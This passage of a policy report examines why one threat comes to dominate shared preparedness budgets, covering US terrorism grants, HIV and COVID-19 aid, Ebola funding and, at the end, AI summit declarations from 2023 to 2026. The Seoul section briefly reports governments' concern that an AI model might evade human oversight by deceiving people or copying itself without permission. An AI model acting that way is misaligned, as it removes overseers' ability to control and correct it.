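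Most of these are shared capacities, since the same laboratory network can test for cholera and for a new virus. But the overall self-assessment score is a simple average. Moving up one level adds 20 percentage points to the score for a single capacity and about 1.3 points to the total, whether the country has improved its laboratories or its plans for a radiation leak. A health minister can therefore see from the scores what is missing but not what to buy first. GAO's count of 36 US capabilities had the same weakness.

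Such scores also predicted poorly how countries would fare against COVID-19 from 2020. The Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by American and British researchers, had put the United States first for preparedness in 2019, but more than a million Americans later died of the disease.

### Which threats drew the money

Preparedness for pandemic influenza benefited first. In January 2006, when the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed fewer than 100 people worldwide, donors met in Beijing and pledged $1.9 billion to fight bird flu and prepare for a possible human pandemic. An influenza pandemic could kill millions, so the low death toll doesn't mean the money was misallocated.

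In February 2014 the United States and about 30 partner countries launched the Global Health Security Agenda to help governments build the capacities that the Regulations required, since most had missed the original 2012 deadline. The Agenda had little new money until Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that year, eventually killing more than 11,000 people. In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola, and about $1 billion of it went to the Agenda. Ebola was thus a focusing event that funded capacity against many diseases. But the money was temporary, and by early 2018 CDC was preparing to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries.

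Donors gave far more aid for the COVID-19 response. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated the total at $13.7 billion in 2020 alone.

But before the pandemic, HIV received the largest share of health aid, according to *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*. Annual aid for HIV rose from $1.4 billion in 2000 to $11 billion in 2015, according to *The effect of facility-based antiretroviral therapy programs on outpatient services*. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* puts HIV's share of health aid in 2007 at either 23 or 47 percent, depending on the data source.

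HIV was killing about two million people a year in the mid-2000s, unlike the rare and feared threats that money went to in the American cases. Its dominance is still a useful test of whether one threat's gains come at the expense of others.

### Whether HIV aid displaced other health aid

Jeremy Shiffman, a political scientist who studies how health problems gain priority, did much to start this debate. In a 2006 editorial, *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda*, he welcomed the attention to HIV and thought it might have increased commitment to other health problems too. He then compiled donors' commitments. According to a commentary by the Center for Global Development, HIV's share rose from around 5 percent in 1992–93 to about 30 percent in 2003–05, while total health aid grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion. On those figures, other health aid roughly tripled, from about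 $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Of Shiffman's broad categories, only family planning shrank in real terms.

In their 2010 working paper *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani looked for losses in dollars rather than in shares. Using data on aid to developing countries from 1991 to 2007, they asked whether a country that received more for HIV then received less for other health problems, and whether HIV aid to one country reduced other health aid elsewhere. Their method allowed for fixed differences between countries, worldwide trends and effects that took a year to appear.

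The researchers found no displacement between countries. Within a country, a 1 percent rise in HIV aid was associated with a 0.09 percent fall in general aid to the health sector, and malaria aid fell a year later. Tuberculosis aid did not fall, which makes sense because HIV greatly raises the risk of active tuberculosis and donors often address the two together. In countries with little HIV, they found no displacement of any kind.

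The paper reports that malaria aid fell 11 percent for each 1 percent rise in HIV aid. The direction of this result is more credible than its size. At that rate, a 10 percent rise in HIV aid would have cut malaria aid by about two-thirds. HIV aid grew many times over in this period, so malaria aid would have nearly disappeared, but it did not.

*‘Show me the money’*, a later study of American aid from 1995 to 2019, supports the view that HIV money was mostly additional, because it rose along with the total. But the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell. The study also cites Rwanda, where about 3 percent of people had HIV. Donors there paid out $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria, then the leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources".

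That complaint could be right even if malaria aid had lost no money. Roger England made a similar complaint about HIV aid in general in the *British Medical Journal*, arguing that it was out of proportion to the harm the disease caused (*The history of AIDS exceptionalism*). His comparison is a reason to look for misallocation but doesn't measure it, because misallocation depends on how many lives the next dollar would save. In the early 2000s HIV drugs cost far more per patient than bed nets, but nets could not help people who already had HIV, and drug prices were falling fast.

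### Whether HIV programmes drew staff from other services

HIV programmes could also harm other services without taking any of their money. A clinic with two nurses cannot quickly hire a third, so if one starts running an HIV programme, fewer children may get vaccinated. *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery* (2012), by the economist Karen Grépin, examines sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010. She found that HIV aid had crowded out childhood immunisation in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers, but had improved some maternal services, such as blood tests during pregnancy.

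The best evidence of benefits comes from PEPFAR, the large American HIV programme that began in 2003. Kates, Crown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing PEPFAR’s Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV*, compared 90 countries that received its support with 67 that received little or none. They measured how much more health improved in the first group than in the second between 2004 and 2022, adjusting for differences such as income and HIV prevalence. PEPFAR was associated with:

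- child mortality 38 percent lower, relative to its 2004 level;
- maternal mortality 29 percent lower;
- measles vaccination coverage 7 percentage points higher.

The mortality results overstate the benefits for other diseases, because HIV kills mothers and children and PEPFAR prevented many of those deaths. Vaccination rates are a better test, because HIV drugs do not directly raise them. But the comparison countries already had high coverage when PEPFAR began, so they had less room to improve. The researchers also acknowledged that there may have been unobserved differences between the two groups of countries.

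Even with these caveats, the study is strong evidence that HIV money did not seriously damage other services on average. It is compatible with Grépin's findings, because an average over 90 countries can hide losses in a small number that have very few nurses. Kates and colleagues suggested that the gains may have come from PEPFAR's spending on staff, laboratories and supply chains. *Impact of global health governance on country health systems*, a study of Nigeria, found that HIV money had paid for repairs to run-down buildings and had especially benefited laboratories. HIV care there was still noticeably better than other care, so the benefits had only partly spread to the rest of the health service.

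### What COVID-19 disrupted

COVID-19 also did more damage to other health services than to their aid budgets. WHO's reports from 2021, the vaccination figures jointly with UNICEF, show how much ground common diseases gained in the first year:

| Measure | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People newly diagnosed with tuberculosis | 7.1 million | 5.8 million |
| Deaths from malaria | 558,000 | 627,000 |
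| Infants receiving three doses of diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine | 86% | 83% |

Tuberculosis diagnoses fell even though the disease had not become rarer, which left more people unaware that they had it and could infect others. WHO attributed about two-thirds of the extra malaria deaths to disrupted prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Vaccination coverage fell again in 2021, to 81 percent.

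Little of this seems to have come from donors moving money. IHME estimates that $12.3 billion of the $13.7 billion in COVID-19 aid was new and that donors diverted the other $1.4 billion, about a tenth, from existing health projects. The estimate leaves out money that governments moved within their own budgets. Clinics had closed, patients were afraid to visit, and health officials had reassigned staff and testing machines to COVID-19. More money for tuberculosis would not have brought back patients during a lockdown. A reserve of trained staff might have helped more, because managers could have responded to the new disease without taking staff from tuberculosis clinics.

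### Whose security

Critics of global health security argue that its priorities reflect the fears of rich countries. In *Global Health Security: Security for Whom? Security from What?* (2011), the political scientist Simon Rushton argued that its policies concentrated on diseases that could spread to the West, and on containing outbreaks more than preventing them. *Power in Global Health*, a literature review, finds this criticism to be a dominant theme, with pandemics taking priority over problems such as diarrhoeal disease in poorer countries.

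Andrew Lakoff's *Two Regimes of Global Health* (2010) distinguished two approaches. "Global health security" relies on surveillance and early warning to prepare for outbreaks that have not happened yet and could reach wealthy countries. "Humanitarian biomedicine" relies on drugs and clinics to treat people in poor countries for diseases they already have, such as malaria and HIV. A contributor to *Digital epidemiology and global health security* likewise argued that treating health as a security issue favours monitoring over education and local health services.

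The world's response to Ebola in 2014 is good evidence for this view. WHO declared an emergency in August, after more than 900 people had died and two infected American aid workers had flown home for treatment. Congress approved its $5.4 billion after a patient had died in Dallas. The State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) explicitly makes protecting Americans from outbreaks abroad its first priority.

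The critique applies less well to health aid as a whole. HIV treatment in Africa was the largest item for years, although it does little to protect people in donor countries, so fear of imported disease cannot have decided everything. But HIV did benefit from being described as a security threat. The UN Security Council debated it as a threat to peace in January 2000, before the largest increases in funding.

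Defenders reply that fear of epidemics can bring in money for laboratories and staff that are useful against every disease. *How health securitisation shapes health system priorities* describes the hope that treating a disease as a security threat will create urgency, which will bring attention and resources. The Global Health Security Agenda used its Ebola money for laboratories, field epidemiologists and emergency centres. In 2021 Guinea ended an Ebola outbreak after 23 cases, in the region where the earlier epidemic had begun. Guinea also had a vaccine by then, so better surveillance was only part of the reason.

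Capacity built for a familiar disease has also helped against a new one. When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014, Nigeria used staff and an emergency centre from its polio programme, and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases. This weakens the case for funding preparedness only as a security measure, though it supports the broader claim that trained staff are useful against many threats. Surveillance helps less with diseases that are already common, because a health ministry still has to pay for malaria treatment even when it knows where the disease is.

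### The Pandemic Fund and the unfinished agreement

The Pandemic Fund is one of two institutions with broad mandates that governments created after COVID-19. The World Bank has hosted it since 2022, and it pays for preparedness in poorer countries. Its first grants, worth $338 million, went to surveillance, laboratories and health workers, which are all shared capacities. The World Bank and WHO had estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year.

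In June 2026 the Fund's board activated emergency procedures that could release up to $220.6 million for an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa (allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026)). That is about two-thirds the size of the Fund's first round of grants. The board considered this part of the Fund's mission, and stopping an outbreak early may well be the best use of the money. But unless donors replace the money, other countries will have less for the laboratories that might detect the next outbreak.

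The second institution is the pandemic agreement, a treaty that member states adopted on May 20, 2025, according to WHO. The agreement cannot open for signature until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the products companies develop from them. In May 2026, member states gave themselves another year to complete the annex (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). They were still negotiating in November, with a new target of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

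The dispute is partly about whose security the agreement will serve. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 because companies elsewhere could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The annex is meant to give countries fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments in return for sharing samples and genetic data quickly. African countries and the European Union have proposed systems that differ in where the data would be kept and when a company's obligations would begin. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should include complete standard contracts for manufacturers or only minimum terms.

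They also have not settled which pathogens it covers. A draft from September 2026 defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that can keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that negotiators were still discussing a list of pathogens and an exclusion for influenza, which has had its own sharing arrangement since 2011. Twenty years after the Regulations replaced most of their list with a test, negotiators were again considering both a list and a test. Either way, the agreement is narrower than the Regulations because it leaves out chemical and radiation emergencies.

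### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile, health aid was shrinking. IHME estimated that it fell by 21 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because American funding dropped by 67 percent, or more than $9 billion (Think Global Health (2025)). OECD's *latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that direct health aid from the main donor governments will be 29 to 46 percent lower in 2026 than in 2024.

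The largest cuts in dollars are to reproductive health, a category that includes HIV. The largest percentage cuts are to malaria (60 percent) and tuberculosis (57 percent). Funding for common, familiar diseases is therefore falling sharply, but these figures don't establish that the money was moved to pandemic preparedness, because total funding is also falling and the OECD gives no comparable figure for preparedness.

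HIV is still a large budget item. A US budget bill before Congress in early 2026 included $5.8 billion for HIV programmes and $300 million for Gavi, the international vaccine alliance (Think Global Health's *One year post USAID global health funding stuck in limbo*). But US agreements with 11 countries would cut HIV funding by between 42 and 97 percent by 2030, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026).

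Cuts to funding for one disease can also weaken defences against others, for the same reason that HIV funding once strengthened them. If a district loses its HIV laboratory technician, it may also lose the person who would have tested the first samples in an outbreak. Poor countries have few ways to make up the loss, since almost 80 percent of their spending on pandemic preparedness and response comes from outside sources.

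The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda were dealing with Ebola at the time. The OECD expected health aid to fall by 47 percent in Congo and 54 percent in Uganda between 2024 and 2026. In June WHO (2026) and Africa's disease control agency asked for $518 million to fight the outbreak over six months. Two weeks later donors had delivered less than 10 percent of what they had pledged, although the US CDC was releasing $107 million (The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026)). In July WHO still had less than half of the money it needed (CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026)).

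By November 17, Congo had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO. The response had not received enough money in time, even though the disease had every advantage that the critics attribute to security threats. It is too early to say how many of these deaths better funding would have prevented. The outbreak involves the Bundibugyo virus, and the vaccine that helped contain earlier Ebola outbreaks targets a different species.

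## Why one threat comes to dominate a shared agenda

Most of the shared arrangements described so far ended up lopsided. Terrorism accounted for 71 percent of the main preparedness grants in 2005, and anthrax and smallpox accounted for about three-quarters of HHS spending on products for the Stockpile. Researchers have offered three explanations for why one threat dominates. A recent disaster may have put it on people's minds (salience), people may find it unusually frightening (dread), or the people who want it prioritized may be well placed to write laws and budgets (sponsorship).

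All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about funding. If salience matters most, funding should follow the latest disaster, whatever it was, and fall as memories fade. If dread matters most, terrorism should get more funding than floods even in years with many floods and no attacks. If sponsorship matters most, funding for a threat should last as long as the people who support that spending keep their influence.

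### Focusing events and news coverage

Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, sudden disasters that move a problem up the political agenda. His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare set out a model in which attention depends on a disaster's damage and deaths, its scope, the media coverage, the number of groups that speak up about it, and the tone of debate about existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland explains by saying there is more politics in earthquakes. A disaster's effect on the agenda therefore also depends on who is ready to use it.

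The September 11 attacks are the clearest American case. Birkland pointed out that they added little information about the risk, which specialists had discussed for years, but greatly changed how the public saw it. Attention can also fade quickly. About three years after Hurricane Katrina, he thought the chance for major reform had already passed because the financial crisis and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had taken over the agenda.

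The disasters that get the most attention are usually also the worst ones, so cases like these can't show that attention itself affects funding. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) separates the effect of attention from the effect of severity. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, a similar storm in India had killed 250 people. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

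Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US foreign disaster office sent relief to 19 percent of them. They measured how crowded the news was by the dates of the Olympic Games and the minutes networks gave to their top three stories. Neither is related to how badly disaster victims need help, so if relief falls when the news is crowded, lost coverage is the likely reason.

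Relief did fall when there was more competing news. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of relief. A disaster when other news was heaviest needed about six times as many as one when other news was lightest. On average, coverage raised the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. It made little difference to the largest disasters, which would have received help anyway. For disasters that would make the news only on a quiet day, the estimated increase was around 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

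Some kinds of disaster are also less likely to make the news. The networks covered about 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but fewer than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After allowing for differences such as country and number of people affected, Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that about 39,000 people had to die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of coverage as an eruption that killed one person.

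This is the best causal evidence for any of the three explanations, but it concerns a small decision. Until 2002, an ambassador's declaration initially released up to $25,000, and more could follow. A preparedness budget takes months to pass and involves many more people. Eisensee and Strömberg acknowledged that the media may influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, because voters have more direct information about problems at home.

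### Dread and neglected probabilities

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on fear of different hazards in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In these psychometric studies, volunteers rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. Two factors accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. "Dread risk" combined lack of control, potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. "Unknown risk" described hazards that were new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects.

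The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts, whose judgements matched annual deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

Terrorism has most of the features of a dreaded risk, although Slovic's best-known studies dealt with technologies and everyday activities rather than attacks. In Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), William Burns added two features that set terrorism apart from other disasters. The attackers mean to do harm, and officials can never sound the "all clear". Unlike a hurricane season, a terrorist campaign may have no clear end, which could explain why concern about terrorism lasts through years without a major attack.

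The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people feeling strong emotion think about how bad an outcome would be and overlook how unlikely it is. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water, telling some that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. The tenfold higher risk raised the average answer from about $70 to about $190 when the description of the cancer was plain, but only from about $130 to about $240 when it was gruesome.

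The experiment was small, and even the students who read the plain version fell far short of a tenfold increase. People seem to handle small probabilities badly whether or not they are frightened. Officials can also deliberately disregard probability, as DHS did when choosing its planning scenarios.

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between policies that would prevent different numbers of deaths. Each choice compared either terrorism or natural disasters with traffic accidents, which served as a common baseline. Respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, according to Vanderbilt Law School. The gap remained among people who faced little risk from terrorism themselves.

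Dread may be only part of the reason. The respondents valued terrorism deaths about the same as traffic deaths, and few people dread driving. The gap could therefore arise partly because respondents gave disaster deaths a lower value. Viscusi suggested that some of them thought people in hazardous places had accepted the risk knowing that others would help pay for the damage. But traffic was the greater personal danger to most respondents, so valuing the two equally may still reflect some extra fear of terrorism.

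A factor of two is also too small to explain the most lopsided budgets. In the earlier example of an office with $60 million, the best split was $40 million for hurricanes and $20 million for attacks. If the office counts every attack death twice, an even split becomes as good as the original one, so the extra weight justifies moving at most $10 million from hurricanes to attacks. By contrast, HHS spent nearly 600 times as much on anthrax and smallpox products as on protective equipment from fiscal 2015 to 2021. Dread could have a larger effect if it also made officials overestimate the chance of an attack, but Viscusi's survey doesn't measure that.

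The extra weight is not necessarily a mistake, either. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) starts from the best studies' estimate that preventing one death through many small reductions in risk is worth roughly $6.5 million. It suggests that dread, ambiguity and lack of control might double this figure for terrorism. An agency that used the higher figure would save fewer lives with the same budget but might come closer to what the public wants.

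Public fears also change. In a later survey, summarised by Newswise, Americans gave more weight to preventing deaths from mass shootings than deaths from international terrorism, even when they thought international terrorism was the greater threat to themselves. Fear of terrorism may therefore depend partly on which attacks have been in the news, which makes dread hard to separate from salience.

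### Sponsors in Congress, agencies and industry

Sponsors are the people and organisations that gain when a programme grows. In Congress they include members whose states receive the money. Small states received larger homeland security grants per person, which Roberts (2005), in *Shifting Priorities*, attributed to how Congress represents states and makes decisions. Wyoming, for example, has two senators, as many as New York. Roberts also found that the grant process drew state and local emergency agencies away from natural and technological disasters and towards counterterrorism. He proposed competitive grants and more public attention to how the money was divided.

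Critics called the grants pork-barrel spending, money that politicians steer to their own constituents. *What Determines Homeland Security Spending?* (2008) tested this charge on state grants from 2004 to 2006. Funding rose with measures of terrorism risk but had no positive relationship with political influence or the party of elected officials. This is compatible with Roberts's argument, because a formula of state minimums and population shares left powerful individual members of Congress little money to steer. States with large populations also tend to contain the more likely targets.

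Both studies explain how money was divided among places better than how it was divided among threats. The guaranteed minimum gave every senator a terrorism grant to defend, but the all-hazards emergency management grant had the same minimum and was still far smaller. Something else must explain the difference in size.

Voters are another possible influence. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Only payments to individuals had this effect, and preparedness spending won no votes.

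Presidents therefore had little electoral reason to prepare, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented, on average, about $15 of future damage. The next project may well be worth less than those already funded. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending for natural disasters, excluding fire grants, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra thought the turn towards terrorism explained this fall.

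Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. When asked about a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, respondents rewarded spending on prevention 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Voters had also approved 82 percent of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found, compared with 75 percent of similar referendums on all subjects.

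These results can be reconciled if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. A relief cheque arrives while the president's visit is still in the news, but few people notice when a new drainage channel prevents a flood. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. However, the imaginary-governor question told people exactly what the governor had done, which real campaigns seldom do.

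Neither study explains why terrorism took priority over hurricanes. If voters reward only what they can see, both kinds of preparation should have suffered, since the terrorism grants were also preparedness spending. September 11 gave terrorism an advantage, but the grants also had organised support from police departments and the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which had an interest in them whether or not voters noticed the results. Birkland described FEMA as politically weak by comparison, unable to mobilise its supporters to keep it out of DHS, while the FBI and CIA stayed independent.

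Suppliers can also be sponsors of a threat. Birkland argued that defence contractors had relabelled much of their work as homeland security after September 11, and that the new system relied too heavily on unproven hardware. The incentive to promote a threat is strongest for a company that has only one large customer, as Emergent did for its anthrax vaccine. However, the evidence that Emergent's lobbying caused the mask shortage is circumstantial.

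### The causes in the earlier cases

The table applies these explanations to the main cases. A threat's loss may have been in share, dollars or staff time, and in some cases it was small.

| Shared arrangement | Gained | Lost | Triggering event | Main sponsors | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defence and FEMA, 1950–1992 | Nuclear war | Natural disasters | Soviet atomic test and Korean War | Defence committees, national security staff | Civil defence law gave attack priority |
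| FEMA under Witt, 1993–2000 | Natural disasters | Nuclear war, and to some extent terrorism | Hurricane Andrew and the end of the Cold War | Witt, state emergency managers | Congress repealed the civil defence law |
| Preparedness grants, 2001–2005 | Terrorism | Natural disasters | September 11 attacks | Congress, police, Office for Domestic Preparedness | Grant laws specified terrorism |
| Preparedness grants since 2006 | Terrorism stayed ahead, by less | Natural disasters | Hurricane Katrina | Congress, states and cities receiving grants | 2007 law made the terrorism purpose permanent |
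| Public health grants and research, 2001–2005 | Bioterrorism | Some local services, other research in share | Anthrax letters | White House, biodefence officials | Dedicated appropriations |
| Stockpile purchases, 2015–2019 | Anthrax and smallpox | Masks and other protective equipment | Anthrax letters, years earlier | Biodefence officials, Emergent | Broad mandate, but separate BioShield money |
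| Global health aid, 2000–2015 | HIV | Family planning, possibly malaria | No single event | Activists, US presidents | PEPFAR had its own law |

HIV fits this pattern poorly, because it was neither rare nor sudden and most other health aid grew at the same time. It did have determined sponsors and a large programme, PEPFAR, with its own budget.

The dread explanation doesn't fit FEMA under Witt well, because the agency gave familiar hazards priority over nuclear war. Salience explains that period better, but the aftermath of Katrina is harder to explain that way. The gap between the terrorism grants and the emergency management grant narrowed over the next two decades, but the terrorism grants remained much larger.

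The response to Ebola in 2026, soon after the American aid cuts, was underfunded, which suggests that even a frightening disease and an obvious emergency may not be enough to secure adequate funding.

### Influenza planning and no-deal Brexit in the United Kingdom

Most of these cases come from the US government, and several involve the same Congress and the same shock. The United Kingdom offers a partial check. Its government kept a single register of risks ranging from floods to terrorist attacks. In the 2017 public version, the government warned that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people in the country, but it expected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza.

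The UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, a 2011 plan for influenza, focused on coping with the effects of a disease that officials assumed they could not stop, and did too little to prevent its spread. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers had no adequate plans for mass testing, contact tracing or a lockdown.

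Influenza was neither new nor especially dreaded, but it had caused the pandemics that planners knew best, including the one in 2009 that preceded the strategy. Its dominance in pandemic planning therefore seems to reflect salience more than novelty or dread. The case also shows the limits of a risk register as a remedy, since officials had quantified both threats but set the figure for new diseases far too low. The Inquiry recommended that planners consider a range of scenarios instead of relying on one worst case for each risk.

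In 2018 and 2019 the government turned to preparing for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal, under the name Operation Yellowhammer. The Inquiry found that this work took people and resources away from pandemic preparedness and delayed or stopped some of it. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic.

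No-deal planning had Cabinet backing and a fixed deadline, while a pandemic had no set date. But some of the work was useful for both. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that knowledge of medicine supplies gained from no-deal planning had helped stop intensive care units running out of drugs. As a minister in that government, he had a reason to defend the work, but his claim is plausible because both emergencies threatened the same supply chains.

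### Which explanation predicts best

Focusing events best predict when money arrives. Large increases followed September 11, the anthrax letters, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19, usually within months. Sponsorship better predicts which threat still has the money ten years later, especially when sponsors have obtained a separate fund or a restriction in law. Terrorism stayed ahead of hurricanes in the federal grants after 2006, as a reader of the grant laws would have expected, although someone following only the news that year might have expected hurricanes to overtake it.

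Dread alone is the weakest predictor of which threat will dominate, since it gives the wrong answer for FEMA under Witt, HIV aid and British pandemic planning. It may still help a programme's sponsors. For example, a member of Congress can defend a smallpox programme more easily when nobody wants to be blamed for leaving the country without vaccine.

The case for sponsorship is weaker than it looks in the table. Any large programme gains defenders, so an investigator who starts from the dominant threat will nearly always find some. The government's anthrax purchases may have resulted from Emergent's influence, but they also contributed to it. Legal restrictions are better evidence because anyone can read them before the outcome is known, but the Stockpile's purchases were very uneven despite its broad mandate.

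The seven cases in the table are too few to separate three causes that often occurred together. Three of the cases follow from the autumn of 2001, when a spectacular attack, a dreaded weapon and new federal money for security all appeared within a few weeks. The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators and journalists look into budgets that have gone wrong. An agency that divided its money sensibly among many hazards would probably have attracted no inquiry, and nobody has counted such agencies.

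## How AI policy agendas combined catastrophic and everyday harms, 2023 to 2026

When governments began writing international agendas for AI in 2023, they included both catastrophic and everyday harms. AI catastrophe means very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or people permanently losing control of AI systems. Everyday AI harms already affect individuals or groups, and include fraud, discrimination, sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) and harm to children. Bundling means dealing with both kinds of harm under one agenda, law, institution or coalition.

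Few governments publish AI budgets by type of risk, so most of the evidence comes from mandates and legal duties. Changes in a declaration's wording are weaker evidence, because governments can stop mentioning a risk and still fund work on it. Experiments on public attention have the same limit, since they don't measure what governments fund.

### Four summits, four declarations

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that covered both kinds of harm. They called fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and several other issues "critically important", and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misused them or failed to control them.

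The agreement was broad, but it gave catastrophic harms more follow-up than everyday ones. For everyday harms, the governments mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere. Their own agenda focused on "frontier" AI, the most advanced models. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and to develop national policies, including tools for safety testing.

The agenda grew at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU added copyright, energy use and worker retraining in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

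The ministers were also more specific about catastrophe than the governments at Bletchley had been. They described two severe risks. A model might help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds above which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government announced that sixteen companies had promised to set their own thresholds. Bias, which governments had named at Bletchley, appears in neither Seoul document.

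The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), adopted in Paris that February, did not include the thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but their own priorities were wider access to AI, competition, jobs and the environment. This is the clearest case of the summits giving less attention to catastrophic risk, because governments had planned specific work on it and then adopted a declaration that left that work out.

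Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, Business Standard reported. The British government said the text did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance. The United States objected on different grounds, with Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

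The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi retained little about any particular harm. Only one of its seven themes, "Secure and Trusted AI", is mainly about risk. Under that theme, governments recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and technical solutions. The text doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, nor does it mention discrimination, fraud, deepfakes or harm to children. It mentions workers mainly as people who need new skills.

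| Summit | Risks in the declaration | Main undertakings |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bias, privacy, deceptive content, misuse, loss of control, "catastrophic" harm | Shared research and national policies on frontier AI |
| Seoul, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight, energy use | Thresholds for severe risks, cooperation between safety institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | Inequality, market concentration, false information, energy use | Wider access to AI, more study of its effects on jobs and energy |
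| New Delhi, 2026 | Security in general, energy demand | Voluntary platforms and guidance |

The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit week as big on investment. Companies made some voluntary promises, including to provide evidence on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

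Catastrophic risks lost prominence as the summits widened, but by 2026 both they and everyday harms had given way to investment and access. The wider agenda may not have caused this shift. Each host had its own priorities, and in January 2025 a government hostile to much AI regulation took office in the United States. The number of endorsers also roughly tripled, from 29 at Bletchley to 88 in New Delhi (91 by the later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). A text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all endorse is likely to be vague on most topics.

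### The British institute's change from "Safety" to "Security"

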